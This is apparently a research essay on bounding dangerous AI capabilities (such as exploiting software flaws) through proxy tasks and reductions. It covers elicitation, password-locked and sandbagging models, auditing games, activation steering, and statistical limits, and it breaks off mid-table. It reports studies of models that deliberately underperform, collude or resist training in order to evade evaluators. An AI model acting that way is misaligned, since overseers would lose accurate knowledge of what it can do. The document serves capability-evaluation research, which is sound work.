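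Redwood Research suggests that people can point out a promising strategy and ask the model to try it. An evaluator who has R already knows such a strategy and can describe it in the prompt during training. But M would then practise the threat task thousands of times, which could improve its ability to attack software, and the evaluator would have to keep the resulting model secure.

### Checking that R does not do the work

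To check that R is not doing the proxy task by itself, the evaluator can again replace the solver with one that returns random text. In the two-version example, R should then score 50 per cent.

Suppose the evaluator improves the sandbox by adding a fuzzer that triggers 40 per cent of the flaws by itself. With a useless solver, R now scores 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 70 per cent. If M triggers 60 per cent of the flaws, independently of the fuzzer, together they trigger 76 per cent and R[M] scores 88 per cent. The gap between the useless solver's score and M's shrinks from 30 points to 18. R is still a valid reduction, but its score is much less informative about M.

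SALSA shows why it matters to check what the code does as well as how hard the task sounds. A secret of length 128 with three ones has only 341,376 possible values, so a program could try them all and use the final test to recognise the right one, without a transformer. SALSA's code instead tests only 10 or 11 candidates in each round. Even 1,000 random candidates would include the right one only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so the transformer must have supplied most of the information.

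MAKER's voting formula provides a similar check. If the model is right on only 40 per cent of votes, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its success rate to about 23 per cent. An evaluator can't assume that every scaffold will make a weak solver worse, because when there is more than one possible wrong answer, the right one may win with less than half the votes.

The evaluator should also run R with a weaker language model that is known to be bad at the threat task, because R's prompts may contain information that only a language model can use, and random text would not reveal this problem. MAKER's prompt, for instance, includes the strategy for the whole puzzle. METR similarly recommends applying the whole evaluation procedure to a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is reasonable.

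### Bringing out a skill or teaching it

If M passes the proxy after training, it may have learned to use its threat skill, or it may have learned the proxy from scratch, for example by noticing that patched versions tend to be longer. The distinction matters mainly for avoiding false alarms. If M still fails after thorough training, the evaluator has a stronger case for inability, whichever way the training would have worked.

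The evaluator can detect some shortcuts by using held-out tasks, such as training M on one kind of flaw and testing it on programs with other kinds, where the length of the patch may no longer be a clue. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks as a sign of overfitting, or adapting too closely to particular examples. Redwood Research describes the opposite risk, that if the two sets have little in common, training may not remove whatever was limiting the model's performance on the test set.

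A weaker model that cannot trigger flaws can provide another comparison. Suppose M improves from 50 to 80 per cent after training on 100 examples. If the weaker model improves from 50 to 78 per cent after the same training, both models probably learned a shortcut. If it stays near 50 per cent, M probably already had some relevant ability. That ability need not be the threat skill, since stronger models also tend to learn new tasks faster.

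The amount of training needed can also be informative. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure it in bits. For each training example, the evaluator records the model's loss just before training on it. The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, so an even guess between two options has a loss of 1 bit. With n examples, the excess description length is

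EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and L is the average loss of the finished model on new examples. It measures how much the model took from the training data that also helps on new data.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 1 bit on the two-version test and end at 0.2 bits. The first model's loss stays at 1 bit for five examples and then drops to 0.2, so its EDL is 5 × 0.8 = 4 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 bits. Both models end up equally good at the proxy, but the first is more likely to have had the skill already.

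Donoway and colleagues say that a single example can be enough to select one of several skills a model already has. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example would show which kind of answer the user wants. Training on random labels, by contrast, gives an expected EDL of zero because nothing in them helps with new data. The researchers warn that learning the answer format can look like learning the task, and recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself. EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons between models should use the same one.

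A low EDL does not prove that M already had the skill, because some skills are simple enough to learn from a few examples. Redwood Research thinks that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. In the two-version test, "choose the shorter program" would be just as easy to learn.

An evaluator can limit how many of the model's parameters change instead of limiting the examples. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and large models have billions of them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. So few parameters cannot store much new knowledge, which suggests that most of the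 skill was already present. The paper describes this as a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching, not as an established test.

Another option is to train M without correct answers from outside. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods can match or exceed training with human supervision on various tasks. If M improves at the proxy this way, the evaluator has more reason to think M could already judge which answers were right.

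### The composite still runs the threat task

Running R[M] means attempting the threat task, which the evaluator chose a proxy to avoid. How serious this is depends on which instances R passes to M.

Some reductions produce only harmless instances. In the earlier persuasion example, R only asks for a $20 donation to charity, so M is doing the threat task on an instance that the evaluator would be willing to run anyway. For software flaws, the evaluator can write small programs that nobody uses and plant flaws in them, so an input that crashes one is worthless to an attacker.

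If such instances are available, however, the evaluator would learn more by testing the threat task on them directly. With 100 flawed programs and a true success rate of 60 per cent, a direct test measures that rate with a standard error of about 5 points. R[M] would score about 80 per cent on 100 pairs, with a standard error of 4 points. Because of the coin tosses, converting that score back into a success rate at the threat task doubles the standard error to 8 points. R[M] also uses twice as many calls to M.

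The composite, R[M], is more useful as a standard for choosing elicitation methods. On the harmless programs, the evaluator can try prompting or fine-tuning M and keep the method that brings it closest to R[M]. They can then use that method in a standalone test on more sensitive programs. This assumes that elicitation works equally well on both kinds of program, which may be wrong if planted flaws are easier to find than real ones.

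Training M on the proxy with only questions and answers avoids attack inputs, at least if M has no tools to write and run them. This is the safest approach when even an isolated run would be too dangerous, such as when M would output a design for a pathogen. But the evaluator then has no composite to compare M with, and has to argue on other grounds that the training would have brought out the skill.

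A proxy may also be worth keeping because it is safer to score. The code for R can run each attack input in the sandbox, record only "A" or "B", and delete the input, so nobody has to read it. This reduces the risk of leaks but makes mistakes harder to find, because evaluators who delete everything can't tell whether M failed at the threat task or R passed it a broken prompt. METR asks evaluators to read every test run in which the model got less than the best score, and NIST, the US standards institute, recommends sharing transcripts so that others can spot problems such as cheating. Evaluators could publish the transcripts for the harmless programs and restrict the rest to a few people with security clearance.

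## How to check that elicitation worked

When a model still fails the proxy after thorough elicitation, an evaluator cannot tell from the failure alone whether the model lacks the skill or the methods were too weak. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's best performance. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and all of them when given several.

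Evaluators can test an elicitation method on a model that has a skill but doesn't show it, provided someone has already measured the model's ability. They apply the method and measure how much of the skill returns. For example, if the model scores 70 per cent when it uses the skill and 20 per cent when it doesn't, the gap is 50 points. A method that raises the score from 20 to 60 per cent recovers 40 of those points, or 80 per cent of the gap.

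### Password-locked models

Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden skills, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues created some in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it does not. They can measure the full skill by using the password, so they know how much elicitation has to recover without it.

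This requires a definition of having a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that does not supply the capability itself. If the task is to translate single French words, a request to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not. By this standard, an evaluator may describe the reduction R to the model, because R contains no method for finding flaws.

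The main experiments tested models with about seven billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU). On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. The two-version proxy also has one-letter answers, so an evaluator who trains a model on it should plan for hundreds of examples.

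More demonstrations did not always help. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below its own performance with the password, however many examples it saw. A large gap also remained on the code explanations, even with good demonstrations. The hidden skill there came from reinforcement learning, which had produced better explanations than imitating the demonstrations could. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered almost all of the hidden performance when they trained the locked model on answers from the model it had learned to imitate when given the password.

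Other experiments used only rewards for elicitation. In one method, the locked model answers 640 problems, the best 64 answers become training examples, and this repeats 50 times. This method recovered most of the model's skill at writing and explaining code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

A lock added by a little extra training may be unusually easy to undo. To check this, the researchers trained small models on a toy task of combining simple functions, with the lock present from the start of training. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number.

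### Evaluators who don't know what is hidden

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested elicitation in a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming, and on which tasks. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on capture-the-flag exercises with tools. The other three were honest, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to mislead the blue team.

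The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Prompting was especially misleading, because different prompts improved Cedar's scores less than those of some honest models. The team was also more than 90 per cent confident that a model called Yew was sandbagging. Yew was the small Llama model with added layers that did nothing, so it performed no better than the small model.

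Training worked much better. In a further 80 person-hours, the blue team trained models on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from the relevant test. Cedar then scored higher than it did when given its password, and the team identified the model. The team ran out of time to train Oak on its capture-the-flag exercises, but a later analysis found that doing so would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

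The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the improvement from training did not come from recovering the hidden skill. Honest models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

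A rise in score is therefore poor evidence of sandbagging, and the blue team still misjudged three of the five models. The difficulty of detecting sandbagging matters less for an inability argument, which depends on how well the model can perform, not on why it was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues found it easier to remove underperformance by training on the evaluation task itself than to detect it, so they recommend that developers concentrate on removal for now.

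### Changing the model from the inside

Someone with access to a model's internal calculations can try to switch a hidden skill back on by changing them directly, a method called activation steering. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden skills in this benchmark but steering could not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked.

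Le and colleagues think the steering failed partly because it used the wrong operation. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. The researchers compare the average list when the model answers honestly with the average when it withholds answers. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction v. Ordinary steering adds some amount of v to h. Reference-grafting instead replaces the amount already there with t, the amount found in honest answers:

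h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv.

In one small model, the amount of v was about −28 with the lock on and 68 with it off. Accuracy stayed low until the amount reached roughly 31, about 61 per cent of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one, and then rose steeply. Setting the amount to zero removes the locked value but falls short of that threshold, and on average it recovered only about a third of the accuracy gap.

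In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered an average of 94 to 101 per cent of the gap on school science questions, depending on the model. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 per cent. On code generation, grafting recovered 92 to 105 per cent in three models built for coding, but only 39 per cent in a general-purpose one.

Both methods failed against circuit-breaking, a form of training that scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. Grafting slightly lowered the score, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19 per cent of the gap. On a circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89 per cent when judged by which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery was 35 per cent. Evaluators should therefore measure recovery using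 answers in the format the real test requires.

Grafting also needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, which an outside evaluator may not have. When Le and colleagues tried a reference that did not depend on the password, they recovered only about 28 per cent.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between positions in a text. The researchers recorded which heads' activity varied together, first under instructions to answer correctly and then under instructions to underperform, or sandbag. Sandbagging weakened the links within groups of heads. The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links, or trained small adjustments to those heads on correct answers.

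On MMLU, these adjustments raised Llama-3.3-70B from 16.5 to 76.8 per cent and Mistral-24B from 24.3 to 71.4 per cent. Full fine-tuning raised Mistral to 68.1 per cent. On Qwen3-32B, the adjustments reached 70.3 per cent, but putting five worked examples in the prompt reached 73.0 per cent. Using five worked examples lowered Mistral's score from 24.3 to 15.6 per cent, so an evaluator can't assume that a prompt that elicits a capability in one model will elicit it in another.

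Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows accuracy after elicitation, in per cent:

| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 |
| Trained adjustments to selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 |

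Fine-tuning did far worse here than in the password-locked experiments above, and worse than putting five examples in the prompt. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues mention budgets of four and sixteen demonstrations in other comparisons, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning of the base model.

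An evaluator can't support a claim of good elicitation just by citing research in which fine-tuning worked. They need to test their own training procedure, with the number and kind of examples they intend to use, on a locked version of a similar model. They should also run methods that need fewer resources and take the best result.

### When fine-tuning removes underperformance

Clymer's analysis for Redwood Research gives three conditions for fine-tuning to work. The model must underperform on the training tasks, the training signal must penalise the underperformance, and the optimisation must then remove it. Clymer discusses these conditions mainly for sandbagging, but they apply equally to a model that simply overlooks a skill.

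Training can miss the problem if the model underperforms only on the test. Clymer imagines a developer who randomly assigns five of ten dangerous tasks to training and the other five to testing. If a model sandbags on only one task, collusion (secret cooperation between AI systems), and that task is in the test set, training never corrects the sandbagging. Something similar can happen by accident in the two-version example. Suppose the training programs are so short that M can spot every flaw by reading them. M then earns full marks without attacking either version, so training doesn't teach it to attack them on the longer programs in the test.

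Models may also be able to recognise text they did not write, so a sandbagging model could imitate demonstrations during training but return to its old behaviour when it generates its own answers. One proposed remedy is to insert human-written passages at irregular points in the model's own output, so that the model can't predict whose text comes next.

Human demonstrations may be worse than the model's own strategy, in which case training the model to imitate them penalises the better method. Suppose experts do the two-version test by reading the code and get 70 per cent right, while R[M] would score 80 per cent. If M learns to imitate the experts perfectly, it scores 70 per cent. Clymer points out that people can make up for some of their disadvantage with effort, for example by spending a week demonstrating something that an agent does in five minutes. In the two-version test, rewarding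 correct answers instead of imitation avoids the problem.

Even with a good signal, the optimisation may not remove all underperformance. If the model underperforms on only a small share of the training tasks, correcting this barely improves its average score, so the behaviour may persist. Rare failures matter when one success at a dangerous task would be enough to cause harm. A sufficiently capable model might also resist the training.

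Clymer still expects supervised fine-tuning to remove ordinary sandbagging quickly, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule and models learn simple rules from few examples. He considers stress tests with locked models useful evidence for this, with three limits. First, the models in these tests underperform because a developer designed them to, and natural underperformance may work differently. Second, models might sandbag in the stress test itself, for example by hiding an ability to resist training, which the developer could test for only after eliciting it. Third, experimenters can check recovery only up to a level of skill they can observe. Greenblatt and colleagues add that the skills they hid may be closer to the surface than naturally hidden ones, because they trained the models specifically to perform well with the password.

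### Hidden skills and skills that have to carry over

Most of these experiments hide a skill and later measure it on the same task. A password-locked coding model gets programming problems, and once the lock is gone, it solves them the way it originally learned to. An evaluator who uses a reduction has no lock to remove. M may find flaws well when asked to, but fail to use that skill when asked which of two versions has a flaw. The elicitation has to get M to connect the two tasks, which may take more than learning a rule such as "do not sandbag".

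DeepSeek-R1 could colour graphs, but it often failed at inverted graph colouring because it did not convert the inverted problem into the ordinary one. Nobody had trained it to hide the skill, so a method that recovers 100 per cent of a password-locked skill might not fix this failure at all.

Some experiments involve more than one task. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and that unlocking could also spread between mathematics and programming. Training on an area outside the lock was much less effective. Le and colleagues used examples of honest answers on school science to recover about 90 per cent of the gap on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

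Whether training on one task improves a model's score on another depends on what the model is hiding. When Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar on one science question, its score on the capture-the-flag exercises rose by 17 points. Oak, which hid only its capture-the-flag skill, gained 7 points on a set of reasoning problems after training on one of them, but did not improve on the exercises. The blue team had tried this kind of training on Oak during the game, saw no improvement on the exercises, and wrongly cleared it.

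But in all these cases, the model already had the second skill in the form that the test required. Training on science questions weakened Cedar's general habit of underperforming, but did not teach it to turn a capture-the-flag exercise into a science question. These experiments therefore show how far the effect of removing a lock can spread, but provide little evidence about whether a model will learn to use one skill as a step in another task.

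### A direct test of carry-over

An evaluator can test this directly with a harmless pair of tasks:

1. Choose two tasks with a written reduction between them. A close match for the software example is to find a list that a faulty sorting program sorts wrongly, and to say which of two versions of a sorting program is faulty. The earlier procedure R still works if the sandbox checks whether the list comes out in the right order with nothing missing.
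2. Confirm that the model can do the task that stands in for the threat task, and that it does badly on the stand-in for the proxy when it receives only the plain question. If it already does well on both, elicitation has nothing to add.
3. Run R[M] on the proxy questions to find out what score the skill makes possible.
4. Apply the planned elicitation to the proxy without running R. Use the same kinds of prompt, the same tools and the same number of training examples as for the real proxy.
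5. Compare the result with R[M] on questions that the model did not see in training.

Suppose M finds a wrongly sorted list for 80 per cent of faulty programs, so that R[M] scores 90 per cent. M scores 60 per cent with the plain question and 84 per cent after elicitation, so elicitation has closed 24 points of the 30-point gap between M and R[M], or 80 per cent. If M had stayed near 60 per cent, the evaluator would know that the same methods could miss a threat skill on the real proxy.

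As before, a weaker model that can't find wrongly sorted lists should go through the same elicitation, to check whether M has only learned a shortcut. If the weaker model improves as much as M, M's improvement is not evidence of carry-over, and the same shortcut may not work on the real proxy.

One pair of tasks is not enough. In experiments by Duchnowski and colleagues, R1's skill carried over to inverted knapsack problems but not to inverted colouring, although both reductions are short. Problems from those experiments could provide further pairs, at least for models that still do poorly on them. Evaluators should favour pairs that resemble the real one in the length of the translation, the form of the answer, and how likely the reduction is to have appeared in the model's training data. Even ten successes on ten pairs leave considerable doubt, because a method that fails on 26 per cent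 of similar pairs would still succeed on all ten about 5 per cent of the time.

Tests on harmless pairs also don't cover refusals and sandbagging, because a model has no obvious reason to hide its skill at checking sorting programs. Evaluators could fill part of this gap by training a password lock into M for the second task. The elicitation would then have to both remove the lock and connect the two tasks.

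None of the four elicitation studies above ran this test, and their recovery rates can't substitute for its result. *Can Computational Reducibility Lead to Transferable Models for Graph Combinatorial Optimization?* (2026) addresses a related question about models built specifically for problems on networks. It covers six problems, including independent set and vertex cover, which reduce to each other by a single subtraction. For five of the six, a model first trained on the other problems did better after 20 rounds of fine-tuning than a model that started from scratch.

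This is encouraging evidence that learning one problem can help with another. But the comparison is with a model that has no earlier training, not with code that runs the reduction, so a model could beat that baseline and still fall well short of R[M]. Specialised network models also don't have to recognise from a question's wording that an existing skill applies.

### Reporting the elicitation effort

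When a model fails a test, readers need to know how hard the evaluators tried to make it succeed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers in five applied fields, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to one testing configuration if it does not report how the model was elicited. It calls such omissions typical of the capabilities literature. It also cites METR's finding that, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. The audit does not cover developers' own safety reports, which may be more or less complete.

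Publishing the details of elicitation lets others find its weaknesses. In its 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, Anthropic tested for dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber capabilities by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues criticized this method because, in their own experiments, demonstrations from a weaker model often left much of a hidden skill unrecovered. They could make this criticism because Anthropic had reported where the demonstrations came from, and not only that it had fine-tuned the model.

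For a proxy based on a reduction, a reader would also need the code for R, the score of R[M] on harmless instances, and the results of any carry-over tests, including the pairs where elicitation failed. Evaluators can publish most of this without revealing anything dangerous. Taylor and colleagues released their locked models and some transcripts, so other teams can try their own elicitation methods on the same hidden skills.

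## What a failed proxy then shows, in numbers

An evaluator first uses the proxy score to estimate the highest plausible true success rate on the proxy, allowing for sampling error. The evaluator then uses the reduction to convert that rate into an upper limit on the success rate at the threat task.

### From a score to a limit

In the two-version test, R tosses a coin when M triggers no flaw. As shown earlier, if M triggers the flaw in a share t of flawed programs, the accuracy of R[M] is

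a = (1 + t)/2, which gives t = 2a − 1.

If R[M] gets 52 of 100 pairs right, the best estimate of a is 0.52, which makes t 0.04. But a more accurate system could also score 52 through bad luck. The one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on a allows for this. It is the accuracy at which a score of 52 or lower would occur only 5 per cent of the time, here about 0.61. The limit on t is then about 0.21, so the result is compatible with a model that triggers one flaw in five.

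This calculation assumes that R checks whether each input triggers the flaw. If R relied on the solver's own reports and the solver reported success on every program, R would be guessing at random and would score 50 per cent whatever the solver's value of t. An imperfect check loosens the limit on t, which rises from 21 to 26 per cent if the sandbox detects only 80 per cent of triggered flaws.

The calculation also assumes that M does as well on the test programs as on real targets. Even if that is true, t is an average, so a model with a t of 21 per cent might trigger every flaw of one common kind and no others. An attacker could then choose targets with that kind of flaw.

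The same 52 correct answers from a standalone test limit M's accuracy at unaided comparison to 61 per cent but put no limit on t. The earlier model that always answers "A" has a 69 per cent chance of scoring 52 or lower, whatever its value of t.

Ruling out low success rates also takes more questions when R guesses by coin toss. A score of exactly 50 out of 100 is still consistent with a t as high as 17 per cent, and 500 out of 1,000 with a t as high as 5 per cent. If R answers "don't know" instead of guessing, its score is t, and if it gets none of 100 questions right, the upper limit on t is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3 per cent.

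The difference is much larger for strict thresholds, such as the earlier one of 99 per cent confidence that the success rate is below 0.1 per cent. An evaluator would need 4,603 questions without a success if M answered "don't know", but over five million if it tossed a coin, even if it scored exactly 50 per cent.

### Reductions that need several calls

Some reductions succeed only if the threat solver succeeds several times. For example, the proxy might be to recover a password split into five parts, each protected by a different flawed program. R calls the solver on each program and joins the parts. If the calls are independent, the composite succeeds with probability t⁵, so with a solver that triggers half of all flaws, it recovers only about 3 per cent of passwords.

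Suppose R[M] recovers no passwords in 100 trials. This gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the composite's success rate, but the upper bound on t is the fifth root of that, about 49 per cent. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as the number of calls increases.

| Successful calls needed per trial | Limit on t after no successes in 100 trials | Trials without success needed to limit t to 10 per cent |
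|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 29 |
| 2 | 17% | 299 |
| 5 | 49% | about 300,000 |
| 10 | 70% | about 30 billion |

R can do much better if it checks each call and retries after a failure. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) calls an algorithm's faults benign if it answers "?" whenever it does not have the right answer. A sandbox makes a model's faults benign in this sense, because R can see which inputs failed and discard them.

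If M has up to ten independent attempts at each program, it gets past each one with probability 1 − (1 − t)¹⁰. After no successes in 100 trials, the upper limit on this probability is still 49 per cent, but the limit on t falls to about 7 per cent.

But attempts on the same program tend to fail together. In the extreme case, M always succeeds on some programs and always fails on the rest, so extra attempts leave the limit at 49 per cent. To claim the lower figure, an evaluator has to measure how often M succeeds on a program after several failures.

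Correlation between the five programs in a trial is a smaller problem. If easy programs tend to occur together, M recovers more passwords than t⁵ predicts, so the calculated upper limit on t is higher than necessary but still valid.

### Tight and loose reductions in cryptography

Cryptographers call a reduction tight if the composite succeeds almost as often as the solver inside it, with little extra computation. *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1996) shows how a loose reduction weakens a security guarantee. It analyses Full-Domain-Hash, a scheme in which the signer hashes a message to a number and then applies their private RSA exponent to that number.

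The reduction turns a forger into a program that inverts RSA, that is, recovers m from m^e mod N. The program runs the forger and answers its requests for hashes and signatures. It inserts the number to be inverted as the answer to one request, chosen at random, and succeeds only if the forger forges a signature for the message in that request. With q requests, the program therefore succeeds about 1/q as often as the forger.

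For an evaluator, forging signatures is the threat task and inverting RSA is the proxy. Bellare and Rogaway consider a forger that computes 2⁶⁰ hashes and sees 2³⁰ signatures. Even if nobody can invert RSA with probability above 2⁻⁶¹, the reduction only limits the probability of forgery to about one half. An AI evaluation with a twentyfold loss would have a similar problem, since a 3 per cent limit on the composite would become about 59 per cent on the threat task.

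A loose reduction is not evidence of an attack. Bellare and Rogaway still consider Full-Domain-Hash better than existing standards that had no such proof, and accept that someone might find a tighter one. Similarly, a limit of 49 per cent on t means the test was too weak to rule out that a model can trigger nearly half of all flaws, but it is not evidence that the model can.

Users of a scheme with a loose reduction can compensate with longer keys, which slow it down. Bellare and Rogaway instead designed a new scheme that adds a random seed before hashing and has a tight reduction. By their estimate, the old scheme needs a 3,447-bit modulus to match the guarantee the new one gives with 1,024 bits. Evaluators can likewise run more trials, but redesigning the proxy so that R needs fewer successful calls usually takes far fewer resources.

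### When the reduction produces unfamiliar inputs

An ideal solver is right on every instance, so it doesn't matter which ones a reduction produces. But a model gets some instances wrong, and the reduction may produce mostly those.

For example, a program that always answers "2" when asked for a factor is right for half of all whole numbers. The earlier procedure for breaking RSA would give it only products of two large primes, which are odd, so the program would fail every time. If an evaluator saw the combined procedure fail 100 times and concluded that the program finds factors of at most 3 per cent of whole numbers, that estimate would be far too low.

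Average-case complexity, the theory of how hard problems are on typical inputs, rules this out by requiring a reduction to map likely inputs of one problem to likely inputs of the other (Levin, *Average Case Complete Problems*). Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, call this condition domination and state it for reductions that make one call.

Let D(x) be the probability of proxy question x, D′(y) the probability of y among ordinary threat instances, and f the translation from questions to instances. For every y, the sum of D(x) over all questions x with f(x) = y must be at most p × D′(y), which means that no instance comes up more than p times as often as it ordinarily would.

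A solver that fails on a share 1 − t of ordinary instances then fails on at most p(1 − t) of the translated ones. If the composite's success rate is at most u, it follows that

t ≤ 1 − (1 − u)/p.

If u is 3 per cent, the upper limit on t is 3 per cent when p is 1, 52 per cent when p is 2, and 90 per cent when p is 10. For example, suppose half of ordinary targets are written in C and half in Java, M can attack only the C programs, and R produces only Java programs. Then p is 2, because each Java program appears twice as often in the test as it does among ordinary targets. M triggers half of the flaws in ordinary targets but none of those in the test.

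Complexity theorists let p grow polynomially with the size of the input. They can do this because they often work with algorithms that can make their failure rate as small as necessary by running for longer. An evaluator, however, has a model with a given failure rate. If the model fails on half of ordinary instances, it could fail the whole test even when p is only 2.

The two-version test can keep p close to 1 because R passes each flawed program to M unchanged, so the evaluator only has to choose programs that resemble ordinary targets. Nobody knows the probability of every program an attacker might target, so p will be an estimate. Evaluators can compare the length, language and kinds of flaw in the test programs and ordinary targets, and measure M's success rate on harmless samples of each.

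Ordinary cases may also be the wrong standard. Impagliazzo gives the example of designing the smallest circuit for a job. An algorithm for checking circuits might work on most of them, but the designer needs it to work on the smallest ones, and those may be the ones it fails on. Attackers also care about particular targets, so evaluators should say which targets their limit covers.

### Turning every instance into random ones

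For some mathematical tasks, a procedure can avoid unfamiliar inputs. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise et al., 2024) defines a random self-reduction as a way to calculate f(x) from the values of f at random points. Each point on its own must be equally likely to be any possible input, but the points may depend on one another.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used this idea to build self-correctors. A self-corrector turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability, using only calls to the original program. The simplest case is a linear function, defined in MIT's lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* as one for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). In *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024), the self-corrector for this case picks a random r and returns P(x + r) − P(r), where P is the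 unreliable program.

Suppose P should calculate 3x mod 11 but gives the wrong answer when x is 5. To find the right answer, the self-corrector might choose r = 9. It calls P on 5 + 9, which is 3 mod 11, and gets 9. It then calls P on 9 and gets 5. The difference is 4, which is the correct value of 3 × 5 mod 11.

Each calculation of this kind calls P twice, so if P is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the calculation is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. Repeating it 11 times with new values of r and taking a majority vote reduces the error rate to at most about 0.03 per cent.

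Decrypting RSA messages under a fixed key has a similar structure. In the earlier example, N was 33, e was 3, and the message 4 encrypted to 31. To decrypt 31, the procedure can choose r = 2 and multiply 31 by 2³, which gives 17 mod 33. A solver that decrypts 17 returns 8, and dividing by 2 gives the original message, 4. Encrypting 4 again confirms the answer.

With a large key, a solver that can decrypt only 1 per cent of random messages would decrypt any chosen message within 299 attempts about 95 per cent of the time. Unlike repeated attacks on the same program, these attempts are independent, because each uses a random value of r. So if the procedure fails 299 times on a single message, however unusual, the evaluator can put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the solver's average success rate under that key. The procedure does not turn one key into another, so the bound does not apply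 to other keys.

Many mathematical functions have self-correctors. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* mentions Lipton's self-corrector, which works for any function that can be written as a low-degree polynomial. It also points out that if a self-correctable problem is intractable in the worst case, it is also intractable on average.

Erata and colleagues report that for over 40 years, experts had to derive random self-reductions by hand. Their automated search, which uses language models to propose new kinds of random points, found reductions for 64 of 80 functions. All 80 are mathematical, such as logarithms and trigonometric functions.

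Random self-reductions have limits even within mathematics. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a result by Feigenbaum and Fortnow about NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Under standard assumptions, a random self-reduction that chooses all its calls in advance cannot turn a solver that works on average for an NP problem into one that always works for the hardest NP problems.

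Most threat tasks lack the necessary algebraic structure. An evaluator can add a random number to x and later subtract its effect, but nobody knows how to combine a program with a random one so that an attack on the result yields an attack on the original. Nor can anyone turn the task of persuading one person into persuading several random people. For these tasks, evaluators have to make the test instances resemble the real ones and accept a limit that depends on how close the resemblance is.

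### Adding incomplete elicitation

If running R[M] is too dangerous, the evaluator has to rely on a standalone score after elicitation. Let g be the share of the composite's advantage over guessing that elicitation brings out, which the evaluator can estimate from the carry-over tests on harmless pairs of tasks. Then

t = (2a − 1)/g.

The table gives the upper limit on t when 52 of 100 answers are correct, for several values of g and of p, the factor in the domination condition.

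| Share brought out by elicitation (g) | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
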